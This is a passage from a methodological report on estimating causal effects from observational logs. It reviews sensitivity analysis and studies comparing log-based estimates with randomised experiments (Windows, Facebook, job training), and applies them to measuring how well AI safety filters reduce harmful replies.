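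C_D² ≤ ((Λ − 1)² / Λ) × (1 − 3 / E[1/(e(1 − e))])

In the example, intentions change the odds from 1 to either 4 or ¼, so Λ is 4. The formula gives 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.5625, which matches the direct calculation.

Chernozhukov and colleagues also suggest reporting a *robustness value*, the lowest shared limit on C_Y² and C_D²/(1 + C_D²) at which a confounder could make the confidence interval reach zero. Ignoring sampling error, the robustness value in the example is about 16%, so a confounder below 16% on both measures couldn't account for all 12 points. Intentions are at 5% on the outcome measure but 36% on the safeguard measure, so an analyst who considered only the outcome would be wrongly reassured.

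Recorded covariates can help analysts judge how strong an unrecorded one could plausibly be. Chernozhukov and colleagues re-examined the effect of being eligible for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, on people's savings. Eligible people had $19,559 more in net financial assets than others, and adjusting for income, age and other covariates cut the estimate to about $9,000 in one model and $8,000 in another. The robustness values were 5.4% and 4.5%. In the first model, an unrecorded feature of employers as strong as income could have overturned the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. Since income so strongly influences both jobs and savings, it is reasonable to doubt that any unrecorded feature is equally strong.

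An analyst of a usage log could make the same comparison with past violations, but the argument would be weaker. Past violations matter mainly because they reveal users' intentions, so the analyst has no good reason to assume that those intentions matter less.

The same limit can cover information that a summary of the text has lost. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) adapt the limit to predict how well a language model will do on a new kind of text. They treat both the writers' traits and any details missing from the model's numerical representation of the text as hidden.

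Estimates are especially fragile when harm is rare. Suppose that half of all conversations have the safeguard, about 1% end in harm, and the estimated effect is −0.5 percentage points. S is then about 0.2 and the robustness value only about 2.5%. A hidden group might account for 5% of conversations and have a harm rate of 8%, compared with 0.6% for everyone else. If only a fifth of the group's conversations had the safeguard, the group would make up 2% of conversations with it and 8% of those without it. That difference alone would make the safeguard appear to reduce harm by about 0.4 percentage points, which is most of the estimated effect.

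## How log-based estimates compare with randomised experiments

Sensitivity analysis depends on a guess about a confounder that nobody recorded. When researchers have an experiment as well as data on people who chose for themselves, they can measure the error directly. They estimate the effect from the self-selected people, using only the recorded covariates, and compare it with the experimental result. In such a *within-study comparison*,

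log-based estimate − experimental estimate = bias + chance error in both estimates

Comparing a log-based estimate with an experimental one measures bias only if both describe the same treatment, population and outcome. Eckles and Bakshy (2017) point out in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* that many earlier comparisons did not meet this condition. In an evaluation of a Mexican cash-transfer programme, for example, many of the gaps between the two estimates may have come from differences in the survey questions. Other comparisons were too small. Two studies let some students choose between a maths and a vocabulary exercise and assigned others at random, but they had only 445 and 202 participants. Even the unadjusted estimates were statistically indistinguishable from the experimental ones, so the studies couldn't show that adjustment had removed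 any bias. Technology companies' logs are large enough to avoid this problem.

### A Windows feature released in two ways

The published comparison closest to the case of an opt-in safeguard comes from Microsoft. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) examines a new Windows feature over two weeks in December 2022. In one sample of about 435,000 computers, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6%. In another sample of about 445,000, users could turn it on themselves, and 4.5% did. The public data include a yes-or-no outcome that the feature was meant to change and a general measure of device performance, but no description of what the feature does.

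The people who turned the feature on were heavier users. Their computers were in use for an average of 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 for the others, and 69% of these users were in the most engaged category, compared with 45% of the others. The covariates also included region, manufacturer, technical specifications and the kinds of apps people used, but not earlier values of the two outcomes.

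Young and Dillon first dropped computers with an estimated propensity score below 2.6% or above 97.4%. This removed 32% of the opt-in sample, including 8% of the computers with the feature and 33% of those without it. They applied the same rule to the experiment so that both estimates covered the same kinds of computer.

For general performance, the raw difference in the trimmed opt-in sample was 0.55, on a scale where the average was about 4. The experimental estimate and the doubly robust estimate from the opt-in sample were both 0.21. Four other methods also came close: linear regression, separate outcome models for the two groups, weighting by the propensity score, and propensity score matching. All five methods had 95% confidence intervals that included the experimental estimate. Without trimming, only the doubly robust interval included it.

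This result is encouraging, but the experiment used as the benchmark had imbalanced groups. Of the computers that got the feature, 49.5% were in the most engaged category, compared with 44.9% of the rest. In groups this large, that gap is about ten standard errors, far more than chance should produce, although Young and Dillon consider the groups well balanced by a common rule of thumb. After trimming, the raw experimental difference was 0.31, and adjusting for the same covariates reduced it to 0.21. The experiment is therefore not a fully independent check on those covariates.

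The results also depended on *tuning*, or choosing a model's settings, such as the depth of its decision trees, by testing its predictions on held-back data. The best models explained about 13% of the variation in general performance. As predictions got worse, the doubly robust estimates generally moved further from the experimental one, and the worst models' estimates were no closer to it than the unadjusted estimate. A random forest with its software's default settings gave an estimate of −55, with a standard error of 84, because a few computers received very large weights.

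LASSO, which LCM uses to learn its weights, explained about 10% of the variation when tuned but only 5% to 6% with its default penalty. The best penalty was close to zero because the sample had hundreds of thousands of computers and only a few dozen covariates. In a log with similar numbers of computers and covariates, LASSO should keep nearly every covariate, and dropping many would be a reason for suspicion.

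All five methods overestimated the feature's effect on the outcome it targeted. They estimated that the feature made the outcome about 54% less likely, but the experiment showed a 43% reduction. (Nearly every computer without the feature had the outcome, so relative and percentage-point reductions are almost the same here.) The adjusted estimates were almost identical to the raw difference.

Young and Dillon suspect a hidden confounder. The product team supplied its standard covariates, which probably describe general performance well but miss whatever drives this particular outcome. The outcome model supports this view. Its *AUC* is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen computer with the outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.54 for computers with the feature and 0.82 for those without it, but nearly 99% of the latter had the outcome, which makes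 the model's performance hard to judge.

The feature may also have had a larger effect on the people who chose it. About 45% of their computers had the outcome. If the feature's true effect on them was 43 points, about 88% would have had the outcome without it, well below the 99% among everyone else. They may have differed that much from the start, or they may have used the feature more. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it excluded computers whose users had already opted in. An AI provider's estimate could likewise be right for the users who chose a strict mode but exaggerate the effect of giving it to everyone.

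The opt-in data ranked the groups of computers by effect in the same order as the experiment. The experiment's estimates ranged from −23 points in the least affected group to −46 in the most affected, while the opt-in estimates ranged from −41 to −56. An analyst could have used the opt-in data to decide where the feature mattered most, but would have overstated its effect in the least affected group by about 80%.

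### Why the sensitivity analysis misled

Young and Dillon also calculated robustness values, using the limit on confounding described in the previous section and a correlation ρ of 0.5. A confounder at 1.31% on both measures could have reduced the estimated effect on general performance to zero, even though that estimate was right. The estimate for the targeted outcome was wrong, but reducing it to zero would have taken a confounder at 74.8% on both measures, so an analyst without the experiment would have trusted the wrong estimate more.

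A robustness value measures how strong a confounder would have to be to reduce an effect to zero. The effect on general performance was only 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak confounder could have cancelled it. The effect on the targeted outcome was 3.6 standard deviations in the experiment, so the sensitivity analysis correctly indicated that the feature had a strong effect, but it did not establish the effect's exact size.

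The size of a safeguard's effect often matters. Suppose a provider will keep an unpopular filter only if it cuts harmful replies by at least half. If the estimated cut is 54% but the true cut is 43%, the provider would wrongly keep the filter. The analyst should therefore calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to bring the estimate down to 50%. With the Windows figures and the same ρ, it would need a strength of about 10% on both measures, which is much less reassuring than 74.8%.

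### What a weak outcome model does to a learned distance

The Windows study didn't test a learned distance, but its failure on the targeted outcome suggests a risk for methods that use one. If the outcome model barely predicts the outcome, its coefficients are mostly noise, and so are the weights. LCM's weights don't show this problem, because LCM divides each coefficient by the sum of all the coefficients. Coefficients of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same weights, 0.75 and 0.25, as coefficients of 0.30 and 0.10, so the matches look equally close in both cases.

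The features that product teams usually record may not predict the outcome a safeguard targets very well. Account age, subscription and hours of use help predict whether someone will return next week, but they may be little help in predicting whether someone will trick the model into giving dangerous instructions.

An analyst can guard against this by reporting how well each outcome model predicts outcomes in held-back conversations, separately for those with and without the safeguard. The analyst can also compare the weights that LCM learns each time it rotates the parts of the log. If past violations get a weight of 0.6 in one rotation and 0.1 in the next, the weights are too unstable to rely on.

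An estimate can be unbiased even when the models predict the outcome weakly. The Windows models explained only 13% of the variation in general performance but still recovered the effect on it. If an outcome really is unpredictable, no feature can confound it. But an analyst can't tell from the log whether an outcome is unpredictable or its causes weren't recorded.

### Past behaviour and link sharing on Facebook

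Having the right covariate can matter far more than having many. Eckles and Bakshy studied whether people on Facebook share a link because a friend did. Friends tend to have similar interests, so they may share the same link without influencing each other.

In the experiment, Facebook hid friends' posts of particular links from randomly chosen users. Users who could see such a post shared the link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% for those it was hidden from, so exposure made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The observational analysis replaced the second group with 677 million cases in which users had simply not been exposed. It grouped cases within each website by propensity scores estimated from different sets of covariates.

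| Covariates | Estimated ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the website | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| Age, gender, general activity and past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All of the above | 7.4 | 10% |

Adjusting for past sharing from the same website removed more bias than adjusting for thousands of other covariates combined. Adjusting for both past sharing and general activity removed 91% of the original bias, and adjusting for the full set of covariates removed 97%. The final estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one.

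The errors look smaller when effects are measured as differences, as earlier sections did for safeguards. The unadjusted estimate was a rise of 0.126 percentage points and the experimental estimate was 0.111, an error of 13%. But sharing without exposure is rare, so even attributing every share to the friend's post would have given an estimate of only 0.130 points. The error in a difference can therefore be small even when the error in the estimated rate without the treatment is large.

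For a safeguard against dangerous biology requests, the equivalent covariate would be the user's past requests of that kind. A provider that has the choice should record this before adding hundreds of general usage features. But it won't help with new forms of misuse. Few people had previously shared the websites that were least popular before the experiment, and every method remained substantially biased for those websites.

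Eckles and Bakshy modelled exposure rather than the outcome, partly because fewer than 0.2% of cases ended in sharing, which left little data for fitting an outcome model. Harmful replies may be similarly rare. Eckles and Bakshy's success is therefore better evidence for recording past behaviour and modelling which users encounter the safeguard than for matching on distances learned from an outcome model.

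### Advertising on Facebook

A larger study on the same platform, *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), had much worse results. It analysed 563 advertising experiments, some of which tested several versions of a campaign, giving 663 comparisons between a test group and a control group. The data included more than 5,000 features for each user, among them up to a month of earlier behaviour on the advertiser's site and Facebook's own predictions of how the user would respond.

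Facebook never showed the advertisement to the control group. Typically, 77% of users in the test group saw it, and whether a user did depended on their activity and on automated auctions for advertising space. To estimate the effect on users who saw it from the experiment, the researchers divided the difference in outcomes between the two groups by the share of the test group that saw it, as in an encouragement design. For the observational estimate, they ignored the control group and compared exposed with unexposed users within the test group. They used propensity score matching and *double machine learning*, which combines models of exposure and the outcome in a doubly robust way.

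The results are in terms of *lift*, the percentage by which an advertisement raises the rate of an outcome among the people who saw it.

| Type of outcome | Median lift, experiments | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

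Where the experiment had found a statistically significant lift, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental result 75% of the time, and the propensity matching estimate 91% of the time. Double machine learning was still closer to the experiment than the unadjusted comparison in about four-fifths of cases, and it removed at least half of the error in more than half of them, but the remaining error was too large for the estimates to be useful.

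Gordon and colleagues attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. Facebook continually updates the predictions its auctions use, but the researchers had most user features only as of the Sunday before each campaign, and Facebook's prediction of a user's response only from the first auction that considered that user. They therefore usually lacked the information that decided later auctions.

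Safeguards can have the same problem, because a provider that puts stricter filters on accounts its classifier flags as risky is choosing them by a prediction of the outcome, much as Facebook chooses whom to show an advertisement. If the classifier updates its score after every message but the log keeps one score per week, matching on the weekly score removes only part of the selection bias. The provider should save the score the system used to assign the filters, though matching will still fail if a fixed threshold on that score alone determines which accounts get them.

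The size of the true effect also helps explain why the two Facebook studies came out so differently. In the link-sharing study, the best estimate of the rate of sharing without exposure was about 9% too low. That error matters little when exposure multiplies sharing by almost seven. But if an advertisement truly raised purchases by 5%, the same error would turn the estimated lift into 15%. With this error, a safeguard that halves harmful replies would appear to cut them by 45%, while one that cuts them by 5% would appear to raise them by 4%. Log-based estimates are therefore much more reliable for detecting large effects than for measuring small ones.

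The outcome models in the advertising study had a median AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.54 in the Windows study, but Gordon and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's AUC and the accuracy of the estimate. A low AUC is a reason to distrust a learned distance, but a high AUC is not enough to show that the resulting estimate is accurate.

### Job training and a test of a learned distance

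Researchers have tested observational methods most often on data from an American job-training programme of the 1970s. Robert LaLonde showed in 1986 that common methods could not reproduce the programme's experimental results when he replaced the control group with people from national surveys. The experiment found that training raised men's yearly earnings by $886, while many of the survey-based estimates were large and negative. The survey groups were a poor comparison because they had earned $14,000 to $19,000 on average in 1975, and the trainees about $3,000. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba later got close to the experimental result with propensity scores, using a subset of men with an extra year of earnings data. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) confirmed that many modern methods come close in that subset with one of the surveys. But the same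 methods also found a large negative "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training began, so the close match may have been partly luck. The estimates for individuals also had large errors, with effects ranging from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the survey data, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data.

Parikh and colleagues used LaLonde's data to test MALTS, a matching method that learns its distance metric from the outcome. They compared the trained men with men from one of the surveys who were not working in the spring of 1976, matching on seven covariates. MALTS estimated an effect of $608, which is 31% below the experimental estimate of $886. After they removed the matched groups whose members were furthest apart, the estimate was $892, within 1% of the experimental one. Matching on a prognostic score produced an estimate of −$898.

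The test favours the learned distance over the prognostic score, but the near-perfect figure is weak evidence. Parikh and colleagues chose the cutoff by a rule of thumb when the correct answer was already public, although the good and bad groups were visibly separate. Removing groups also changes which men the estimate describes, so $886 may no longer be the right target. When the researchers applied seven methods to the experimental data, where there was no confounding to remove, the estimates ranged from $509 to $1,165, so a method can easily come within $6 of the benchmark by chance.

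### How far the evidence carries over

Of these studies, only the MALTS test used a learned distance. Lanners and colleagues tested LCM on data with simulated treatments and outcomes, so how well it corrects for real self-selection is unknown.

None of the studies concerned an AI safeguard or had to turn the text of conversations into covariates. No published study appears to have compared a learned-distance estimate of a safeguard's effect with an experimental result. However, an AI provider can draw the treated and comparison groups from the same product in the same weeks and measure their outcomes in the same way, which LaLonde could not do.

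The findings about data are the most likely to apply to AI safeguards, because trimming, records of closely related past behaviour and knowledge of how the system selected its users affect any method that relies on recorded covariates. An error of 31% in a job-training study or 10% in a link-sharing study is a poor guide to the likely error for a refusal policy.

### A study that would test the method directly

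A provider could test log-based estimates directly with an opt-in safeguard, such as a stricter policy on borderline chemistry questions. It would first ask every eligible user whether they want the policy and record the answer. It would then split the users at random into two halves. Users in the first half get what they chose, while a coin flip decides for each user in the second half, regardless of their choice. If the provider normally assigns the safeguard with a risk classifier, it can record the classifier's decision instead of the user's choice.

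Recording people's choices in both halves would resolve the ambiguity in the Windows study. The randomised half shows the average effect on everyone. It also shows the effect on the people who wanted the policy, because only some of them were randomly assigned to it. The provider can then tell whether a matched estimate is biased or correctly describes a group that responds more strongly.

The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four groups (with and without the safeguard in each half) needs roughly

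n = 4p(1 − p) × (2.8/δ)²

accounts, where p is the share of accounts with a harmful reply. If p is 1% and δ is 0.2 percentage points, n is about 78,000, or more than 300,000 accounts in all. Matching would need more than this, because it discards some accounts and uses others repeatedly, and because few people may opt in.

The analysts should see only the half in which users got their choice. Before anyone shows them the experimental results, they should fix the covariates, the number of neighbours and the rule for discarding poor matches. This would prevent them from adjusting a cutoff until the answer looks right. They should run LCM alongside propensity matching, prognostic score matching and a doubly robust method, so that the test shows whether the learned distance adds anything. A useful measure is

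share of bias removed = 1 − |matched estimate − experimental estimate| / |raw difference − experimental estimate|

If the raw difference is −12 points, the matched estimate −5 and the experimental estimate −4, matching has reduced the bias from 8 points to 1, or by about 88%.

Analysts could find out which records matter by repeating the analysis with and without past violations, and with and without the text of the opening prompt. They should also use at least two outcomes, such as harmful replies and whether users return the following week, because the Windows methods succeeded on one outcome and failed on another.

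The same study could test whether the warning signs predict the error in the log-based estimates. Before learning the true error, the analysts would record each outcome model's AUC, the covariate balance, the robustness values and the results of any negative controls. Reviewers would read a sample of matched conversations and say whether they suspect a missing confounder, so that the study could also test whether their suspicions predict the error.

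Testing one safeguard would not be enough to judge the method, given how much the errors varied across the advertising campaigns. A provider could get more comparisons with little extra work from A/B tests of filters. If a test group has a filter and only some of its users ever trigger it, the analyst can compare those users with the rest of the group, as Gordon and colleagues did, and use the control group to find the true effect. The provider would have to do this before it deletes the logs. An earlier version of the advertising study covered 850 experiments, but the later version covered only 563 because Facebook's retention rules had removed the individual records that the new analysis needed.
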